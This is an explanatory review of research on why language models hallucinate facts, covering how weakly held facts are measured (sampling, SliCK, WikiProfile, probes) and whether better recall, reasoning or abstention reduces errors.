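# Weakly encoded knowledge and hallucination in language models, and whether reinforcing known facts reduces it

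## What a hallucination is and how a model's hold on a fact is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, leaves many facts in the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model can therefore name the capital of France without consulting a search engine or document. On more obscure questions, it often gives a wrong answer just as fluently. Researchers call such answers hallucinations.

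Some hallucinations concern facts that the training text barely mentioned or never contained. Others concern weakly held facts, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong when asked the same question many times. Researchers disagree about how much hallucination comes from weakly held facts, and about whether further training that strengthens them makes a model more accurate or only more confident in its mistakes. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement, because researchers often count different things as hallucinations.

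### What counts as a hallucination

A factual hallucination is a fluent but false statement about the world that a model produces from its parameters, without search or a supplied text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

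In early research on machine-generated text, "hallucination" meant output that was unfaithful to a source document, as Kim, Gal and colleagues recount in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model writes in its summary that the regulator rejected it. Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) now separate these faithfulness errors from factuality errors, which conflict with the real world. Weakly held facts matter for factuality errors. In the vaccine example, the model already had the correct fact in its input, so strengthening its memory of vaccine approvals would be an odd way to fix the error.

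In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination differently, as output inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treat factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer "Tokyo, 2021" is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. This is reasonable, because only new information can fix that error. But applying the definition strictly requires knowing what the training data contained, and outsiders seldom do. Most experiments instead compare the model's answer with a reference answer from a dataset, called the gold label.

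Even among researchers who do that, definitions differ in ways that change the numbers:

- Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count any answer that differs from the gold label.
- Kim and colleagues count a wrong answer only if the model gives it without expressing doubt. "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July" falls outside their definition.
- Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count a wrong answer only if the model answered the same question correctly before they trained it further.

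If a model never had the fact and confidently makes up an answer, it is therefore hallucinating by the first two definitions but not by the third. Kaplan and colleagues measure forgetting, and their rates cannot show how many false answers the model gave to begin with.

Kim and colleagues audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work.

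A model's measured hallucination rate can depend as much on how a study treats abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or replies "I don't know", as on how much the model knows. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about entities from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had the same knowledge score, with 38.80% of each model's responses matching the entity's description, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%, respectively. The difference is due to abstention, which by subtraction was about 31% of responses for Llama and under 3% for Gemma.

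A hallucination rate also depends on its denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, posed 6,000 hard questions and divided wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had only 16% accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, less than half as many as GPT-5.

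### Two senses of "weak"

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a model might fail on a fact. The parameters may not contain the fact (an empty shelf), or they may contain it in a form that an ordinary question does not bring out (a lost key). The paper calls storage "encoding" and tests it by having the model complete the kind of text it learned the fact from. "Recall" is the ability to produce a stored fact in answer to a simple question. Fixing missing facts requires more pretraining data or a larger model, whereas later training might make stored facts easier to recall.

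A model's knowledge of a fact may seem weak because the fact is stored weakly, for example because the training text mentioned it only twice, or because it is stored well but the question fails to retrieve it. Papers use "weakly encoded", "weakly known" and "partially accessible", usually to describe the same observation, that the model sometimes answers correctly. Either cause could produce this result, so a count of correct answers can't establish that a fact is weakly encoded.

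Rewording the question is an easy way to look for facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. Kim and colleagues take a question that the model got wrong and try paraphrases that add no hints, along with different instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt succeeds, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every attempt fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. The labels change little after about ten paraphrases. More attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the fact is out of the model's reach.

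The labels also depend heavily on the instructions. When the prompts asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%. Most of the confabulations were therefore no longer hallucinations under the team's definition, although the model's parameters had not changed.

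### One question, 128 samples

To compare the measures, suppose someone asks a model, "In which town was the botanist Edda Lorn born?" Lorn is fictional; let the right answer be Ribe, a small town in Denmark. The model answers 128 times, each time drawing its tokens at random according to the probabilities it has computed. It answers "Ribe" 12 times and "Aarhus", a much larger Danish city, 60 times. The other 56 answers are spread over many places, none of which appears more than a few times.

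Accessibility is the share of samples that are right, which for the Lorn question is 12 out of 128, or 9.4%. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Beyond Reasoning*, with a model that must answer without writing out any reasoning. When they choose training questions, they call a fact inaccessible at 0 right answers out of 128, partially accessible at 3 to 64 (as with the Lorn question), and highly accessible at 65 or more. They leave out facts with 1 or 2 right answers because these are too hard to tell from noise.

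Such a count is an estimate. Twelve correct answers in 128 samples are consistent with a true rate of roughly 5% to 16%. A count of zero is even less conclusive, because a model with a steady 1% chance of answering correctly would give no correct answers in 128 samples about 28% of the time. Yang and colleagues make the same point, and treat accessibility as a guide to how easily a model produces a fact, without claiming that it proves the fact is stored or absent.

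Many evaluations use greedy decoding instead of random sampling. The model always takes the most likely next token, so it gives the same answer every time. For the Lorn question, that answer is "Aarhus". (Greedy decoding chooses token by token, so it can miss the most frequent complete answer when several answers begin alike, but the two usually coincide for short answers.) The output doesn't show that "Ribe" had a 9% probability, and the question scores zero, just as it would if the model had never encountered Lorn. A majority vote over many samples does no better, because "Aarhus" is also the most common answer among them. Yang and colleagues saw only marginal gains when they replaced the greedy answer with a vote over 32 samples.

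A kinder measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If the samples are independent and each is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 9.4%, the Lorn question has a pass@1 of 9%, pass@8 of 55%, pass@16 of 79% and pass@32 of 96%. Researchers plot pass@k against k before and after training to see whether the training brought out answers that the untrained model would have found with more samples.

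When k is high, random guessing can also produce a correct answer. A model that has no information about Adam Kalai's birthday and picks one of 365 dates at random each time would have a pass@256 of about 50%. A high pass@256 is therefore decent evidence of stored knowledge when the possible answers are thousands of surnames, but poor evidence when they are dates, countries or professions.

### The four SliCK categories

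The most common way to sort facts by how well a model holds them is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). It uses both the model's greedy answers and randomly sampled ones.

For each question, the team wrote ten prompts. Each prompt opened with four solved examples of the same type, drawn at random, so a question about where a place is located followed four other location questions. They took one greedy answer and 16 random samples per prompt, for a total of 10 greedy answers and 160 samples per question. A greedy answer is fixed for a given prompt, but changing the four examples can change it, so greedy decoding can be right "sometimes". The example questions and shares below come from their experiment with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on EntityQuestions,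 a set of short questions generated from a database of facts.

| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Random samples (160) | Example, with the gold label | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right, some wrong | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
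| WeaklyKnown | all wrong | at least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | all wrong | all wrong | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts are the weakly held ones, and together they make up 40% of the total for this model. The Toledo question closely resembles the invented Lorn question. The model answered "Punta Gorda" to some prompts and "Belmopan", Belize's national capital, to others. The Lorn question would be WeaklyKnown if the greedy answer were "Aarhus" for all ten prompts, and MaybeKnown if it were "Ribe" for even one of them.

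SliCK categories and accessibility counts do not correspond exactly, partly because the studies used different temperatures, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Yang and colleagues sampled at 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while Gekhman and colleagues used 0.5, which favours likely answers. If each town name were a single token, moving from 1.0 to 0.5 would square every probability and rescale the results to add up to one, and "Ribe" would drop from 9% to about 4%. A fact near the edge of detection could therefore be barely accessible in one study and Unknown in the other.

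Gekhman and colleagues checked the label "Unknown" by training the model on other questions and then testing it on facts they had labelled Unknown. It got at most 3.2% of them right, so few of those facts were ones it could readily recall. When they used fewer than the full ten prompts to assign the labels, the model could answer more of the supposedly Unknown facts after training. The labelling takes 170 model runs per question, or more than 15 million for the dataset, which is one reason the team tested a single model. The categories describe a fact relative to a particular model, so the labelling has to be repeated for each new model.

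Later studies use only some of the categories. Kaplan and colleagues kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts for their main experiments, which gives a clear contrast between old and new knowledge but leaves out the weakly held facts in between. Gekhman and colleagues trained separate models on each category and found that the category affects how well a model later uses its existing knowledge.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

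The same 128 samples also give a rough measure of the model's confidence. Its most common answer, "Aarhus", appears in 60 of them, or 47%. Other studies measure confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or ask the model to state a percentage. The three methods can give different results.

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Across many questions on which its most common answer takes about 47% of the samples, a calibrated model is right about 47% of the time. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so the mistake about Lorn can't show by itself whether the model is calibrated. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A model that is right one time in ten, with 10% confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated even though most of its answers are wrong.

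Simhi and colleagues sort errors by certainty as well as by knowledge. The Lorn error combines some knowledge with low certainty, which they call hesitation. If "Aarhus" instead took 120 of the 128 samples, even though the model reliably answered "Ribe" to a differently worded prompt, this would be a high-certainty error on a known fact. Such an error is harder to catch because repeated sampling mostly returns the same wrong answer. Any training that concentrates probability on the model's most likely answer could in principle turn hesitation into a high-certainty error.

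Calibrated confidence is useful for deciding when to abstain. Jackson and colleagues score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, then average over all questions and multiply by 100. Under that rule, an answer with a 47% chance of being right scores 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 on average before scaling, so abstaining is slightly better. Plain accuracy scores errors and abstentions both 0, so under it a model should always guess. A model that refused every question would score 0 under the penalty rule, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the November 2025 results. A low rate of false statements is therefore hard to interpret without the number of right answers.

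### How training changes the odds

Two kinds of further training can raise the share of the model's answers that are "Ribe". In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies the question and the answer "Ribe", then adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. The procedure is the same whether the model previously gave that answer often or never.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates several of its own answers to a question, called rollouts. A grader scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader may use a gold label, but the model never sees that label as text to copy. RL can therefore reward a right answer only if one appears among the rollouts. For the Lorn question, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one "Ribe" is its pass@16, 79%. With groups of five, the size that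 Yang and colleagues used, the chance is 39%.

Their algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each rollout against the others in its group. It gives every rollout an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update pushes that answer up or down:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO reinforces a right rollout more strongly when fewer rollouts in its group are right. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each group has 16 rollouts. If one rollout is right, the group mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The right rollout's advantage is then (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about 3.9. If 12 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.433, and each right rollout's advantage is 0.25 / 0.433, or about 0.58.

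## The view that most errors are failures to recall stored facts

RL can reward only right answers that the model already gives some of the time, so its effect on hallucination depends on how many false answers concern facts the model has already stored. Calderon and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most false answers from the strongest models concern such facts. They found that these models had stored nearly all the facts in their test but often failed to produce them when asked an ordinary question. If this holds generally, larger models and more pretraining data will improve factual accuracy only a little further, while better recall could improve it a lot.

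Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, also treat factual question answering as mainly a problem of access, because a model's greedy answer gives only a lower bound on what it has stored. Yang and colleagues interpret their RL results the same way, since training made the model reliably give right answers it had rarely given before, without teaching it new facts.

### How WikiProfile tests storage and recall

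The Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money names its founders as three former members of the band Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. An ordinary benchmark would turn this fact into one question. Calderon and colleagues wrote ten questions about it, and ten about each of 2,149 other facts from Wikipedia, to make a benchmark called WikiProfile. The ten questions are of three kinds:

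- Two encoding tasks give the model the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear, typically about 100 words. In one, the model continues the text ("…along with bassist"). In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence.
- Four ordinary questions come without the article. Two are direct, which means that the answer is the name that comes later in the article (Bobby Paterson). Two are reversed, so the answer is the name that comes earlier (Love and Money). Each direction has one question in wording close to the article's and one in conversational wording.
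- Four multiple-choice versions of the ordinary questions test whether the model can recognise the answer.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a grading model compared the answers with the gold label. The grade for a question is

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

which leaves out refusals and partly right answers. A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions. Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately. One successful reproduction is enough to show that the parameters hold the fact, they argue, whereas knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction.

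The team ran the ordinary questions with and without "thinking", the text that a model writes before its final answer, either because it was trained to or because it was prompted to reason step by step. The team ran the encoding tasks only without thinking, to make it harder for a model to work out a fact it had not stored.

These results sort facts into five profiles. An encoded fact counts as direct recall if the model answers correctly without thinking, recall with thinking if it answers correctly only with thinking, and recall failure if it does not answer correctly even with thinking. An unencoded fact is an encoding failure, unless the model answers correctly with thinking, which the team calls inference without encoding.

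A badly written question could look like a recall failure, so the team checked for this. They used automated filters with web search to discard facts whose questions were vague or had several correct answers. They then reviewed the 237 facts on which each of four strong models had failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. They also checked another 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, and found three errors. Faulty questions are therefore unlikely to explain much of the results below.

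### What the models stored and what they could recall

The study covered 13 models and about 4.5 million responses. The table gives the results for seven of the models, as percentages of facts. It leaves out inference without encoding, which accounts for 1% or less of facts in each.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
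| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. Thinking reduced those figures to 11% and 12%. Even with thinking, recall failures outnumbered encoding failures by about seven to one for Gemini 3 Pro and three to one for GPT-5.

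The claim that recall is the bottleneck applies to large models but not to small ones. Gemma 3 1B, which has a billion parameters, had not encoded 85% of the facts.

Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma 3 family that increasing a model's size improves what it stores more than what it can recall. Encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% between the smallest and largest versions, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model that stores more facts also has more it can fail to recall. Dividing direct recall by encoding gives the share of stored facts that each model could produce without thinking, and this rose from 6% in the 1B model to 24%, 37% and then 47% in the 27B model. Scale therefore seems to improve recall as well as storage, even though the larger models had presumably stored more of the difficult facts.

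### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, and 99.5% of popular facts, taken from the most-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. At least on Wikipedia facts, the strongest models failed more often to recall rare facts they had stored than to store them in the first place. Researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited capacity.

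Recall also depended on the direction of the question. Berglund and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A, an effect called the reversal curse. A natural explanation is that the model learned the association in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues found the same weakness in 12 of the 13 models they tested. GPT-5, for example, correctly answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reversed questions for 74%.

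In the multiple-choice versions, however, the models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and nine did better. A model that had no link from Bobby Paterson back to Love and Money should do poorly in either format. Calderon and colleagues therefore call the reversal curse a recall problem. The pattern held when they included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

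The multiple-choice evidence is limited because a model can sometimes pick the right option by ruling out the others. The reversed question about Love and Money asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is "Friends Again", which a model can reject without knowing anything about Paterson. If reversed questions tend to have easier wrong options than direct ones, models could do well on them even when the stored association is weak.

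A similar split between recall and recognition can appear after further training. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning models on a specialised domain lowered their exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 65% to 44%, but their scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. This suggests that the training disrupted recall but left most of the knowledge in place. However, the benchmarks cover different facts, so the comparison cannot show that a model still knew a particular fact it failed to recall.

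### Signs of knowledge inside the model

Researchers can also look for stored facts in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is right. If a probe can pick out right answers that the model rarely gives, the model must be computing something about their correctness that its output does not reflect.

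Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained such probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found the strongest signal at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this improved accuracy only a little on questions that the model usually got right, but by as much as 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer, alternated between two answers or gave many different ones. The invented question about Edda Lorn's birthplace would fall into one of these groups.

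Some of that gain comes from how the groups are defined, because a majority vote almost always fails when most samples are wrong, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The probes transferred somewhat between sets of factual questions but poorly between unlike tasks, such as from factual questions to sentiment analysis, where they seldom beat a simple measure based on token probabilities. So these models may have no general "truth" signal, but they do contain some information about which factual answer is right.

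A signal that an answer is wrong does not show that the model holds the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test, which scores a model on its ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones for the same question:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called B58. There were two acceptable answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Ranking the answers by these probabilities puts three of the eight pairs in the right order, so K is 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer is true, and ranking by the probability of "True", gets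 five pairs right. A probe of its hidden states gets all eight. The hidden states therefore held enough information to separate the right answers from the wrong ones, even though the model would usually have answered "BMW".

Gekhman and colleagues applied this test to about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. They define a model as having hidden knowledge when K is higher using its internal information than using any measure based on its output probabilities. All three models they tested had hidden knowledge. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

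They also found facts that repeated sampling did not recover. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions, even though the model had never produced it. In practice, RL cannot recover such facts either.

This is good evidence that models sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored, but it does not show that such failures cause most errors in these models. The probe identified the right answer in only about one in six of the questions where sampling never found it (9% divided by 56%). A better probe might find more, and the team treats its probe as one of many possible internal tests. Still, the models' small size (7 to 9 billion parameters) and the WikiProfile results for models of similar size both suggest that many of the remaining facts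 were not stored.

### Why thinking helps with simple questions

On WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to think had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts that models had not encoded, the figure was below 20%. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones. It also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

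Thinking helps language models answer simple factual questions, such as where Oasis played their first gig, even though these questions require no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues tested whether thinking helps only by making answers more varied. They measured how often each model was right at least once in eight attempts, and how often it was right nearly every time. More variety should raise only the first number. In models trained to think, both rose. In the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more parameters, which were only prompted to reason step by step, the first rose but the second fell. Prompting a model to reason when it hasn't been trained to do so may therefore make its answers less consistent.

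*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated the causes more directly, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) and two sets of 1,000 questions, one from SimpleQA-Verified and one from EntityQuestions. Reasoning raised pass@k at every k up to 100, nearly doubling it in some cases, so it brought out answers that 100 attempts without reasoning had missed. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, so breaking problems into steps was probably not the main benefit.

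Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered. But on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never fully matched real reasoning.

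The rest came from the content. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the remaining list with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k, and did much better than meaningless text of similar length. They call the effect factual priming: recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without reasoning named Jitari Malla. With a list of the other kings from its own reasoning, it correctly named Birendra. (One could also say that the list let the model work out the answer by elimination, so the line between recall and inference is not always clear.)

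Priming can also cause wrong answers, because the model recalls the related facts from the same unreliable memory. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a search-enabled model. On EntityQuestions, final answers were right 71.1% of the time when all the facts were correct and 32.2% when any was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions and from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified.

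Models trained to reason do not necessarily reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports this for four such models on two sets of trivia and search questions, and proposes using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason this way.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two encoding tasks, but as known only if it passes all four ordinary questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each task or question, and that the results were independent. It would be scored as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66%. The scoring rule would produce this 33-point gap, which is about the size of the one found for GPT-5, even though the tasks and questions were equally difficult.

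The results are not actually independent, because a model that fails one question about Love and Money is more likely to fail the next, so the rule alone would produce a smaller gap. We can partially correct for the rule using the published figures. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four ordinary questions for only about 65%. Counting only the direct questions would halve its failures on encoded facts, from 35% to 17%. That is still more than three times the 5% of facts it had not encoded. Recall remains the larger problem on this benchmark, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

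Calderon and colleagues also varied the 0.5 threshold. Even at 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly everything, while recall failures became relatively more important. A second grading model agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. Eight responses per question were enough to estimate overall pass rates to within about half a point. In 104 comparisons, they found no significant difference in success between article-like and conversational wording. The results look solid under the chosen definitions, but none of these checks used the same rule for both tests instead of "any" and "all".

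### Lost keys or faint traces

The encoding tasks give the model about 100 words of context, which might let it infer an answer it had not stored. The team excluded guessable facts and made sure the context did not contain the answer. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of facts, so a weak model can seldom infer the answer from the context, but a stronger model may be better at using the clues. A useful control would be to run the same tasks on facts that became public after a model's training, to measure how often it can succeed by inference.

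Even if the model is not guessing, a fact that passes the encoding test may be only weakly stored. The model could then use it to complete a familiar article but not to answer a question without that context. Calderon and colleagues would call this a recall failure, although training the model on the fact more often might well fix it.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides evidence that a model that recognises an answer but can't recall it may be only partway through learning the fact. The study fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves, and the gap usually closed with more training. This weakens the argument from multiple-choice results.

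The same experiments also support the recall view. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The models had demonstrably learned the facts and then lost the ability to recall them. Both processes probably occur in large models, and WikiProfile can't distinguish them. For rare facts, where recall is worst, the faint-trace explanation initially seems at least as plausible, but thinking recovers many of these facts without any new training, so the traces often contain enough information to give the answer.

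### Beyond Wikipedia

Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in their training data, so the fact that models store nearly all Wikipedia facts may be weak evidence about how well they store more obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Even their least-viewed pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an encyclopedia article.

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects the models came up with. On subjects it did cover, the auditors could verify 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims and found 1.2% to be false; the rest were unverifiable. On subjects outside Wikipedia, they could verify 57.6% of the claims in articles by frontier models. Unverifiable claims may still be true, and the audit does not separate storage from recall, but it shows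 how much of what models write about is outside WikiProfile's scope.

Other tests suggest that many obscure facts are missing from the models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share-index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least-covered events, the models could neither produce the right answer nor recognise it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve that depends on model size and on how often a topic appears in the training data. Larger models can recall references on less-cited topics, so bigger models and more data still help with this kind of fact.

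### Recall failures that are not hallucinations

The 26–34% of facts that the strongest models failed to recall directly is not a hallucination rate. A model that is always right on three of the four ordinary questions and always wrong on the fourth counts as not knowing the fact, even though three quarters of its answers are true. A model that is right in five of eight attempts at each question counts as knowing the fact, even though it states something false in the other three. Weakly held facts can therefore be counted as either known or unknown.

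Refusals further complicate the comparison, because a model that says "I don't know" has failed to recall the fact but has not hallucinated. WikiProfile excludes such answers from grading, and they were rare, so most of its recall failures did involve false answers. But the models were told to give only a short answer, so they had little opportunity to express doubt.

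## The view that errors come from unlearned facts and rewarded guessing

A model asked about a fact it never learned can only guess or abstain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining pushes a model towards guessing, even if every statement in its training text is true. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They also argue that models keep guessing after later training because most benchmarks score an abstention no better than a wrong answer. If they are right, better recall would fix only some of the errors, and developers should also teach models to abstain.

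### What facts that appear once can predict

Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from general rules. Ordinary text contains many sentences about such facts, so a model that predicts text well must give sentences of this kind some probability. But there are far more possible false sentences of this kind than true ones, so nearly any that the model makes up will be false.

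How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text left out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once, because when there are many of these, many other facts were probably left out by chance. Suppose a text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. Then roughly 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave.

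Kalai and Vempala use this estimate to set a minimum on errors:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − small correction terms

A calibrated model trained on this text would invent a birthday in about 20% or more of the birthday statements it generates.

The unavoidable errors in this result concern facts that never appeared in the training data. Facts that appeared once are used only to estimate how many facts are missing, so the result doesn't imply that models get once-mentioned facts wrong. A model that memorised every birthday it saw, even once, and guessed the rest would still satisfy the bound. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, these errors come from "empty shelves", or facts the model hasn't encoded, and the theorem doesn't cover weakly held facts.

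Kalai and Vempala also point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear several times in its training text. The title of a published article, for example, usually appears in several indexes and reference lists, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another explanation for these errors, since a model's parameters must store much more than article titles.

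### Why writing is at least as hard as checking

Kalai and colleagues reach the same result with a more general argument. They compare generating true statements with labeling statements as valid or false, which looks easier. In their labeling test, half the statements are valid and drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are false and picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods.

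Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. If there are E possible falsehoods, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. It can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to errors when the model writes:

- If it accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a fairly high probability and will sometimes generate it.
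- If it rejects a valid statement, the model gives the truth too little probability. The model's probabilities must add up to one, so a calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other low-probability statements, nearly all of which are false.

With V as the number of valid statements and δ as a measure of miscalibration, the result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

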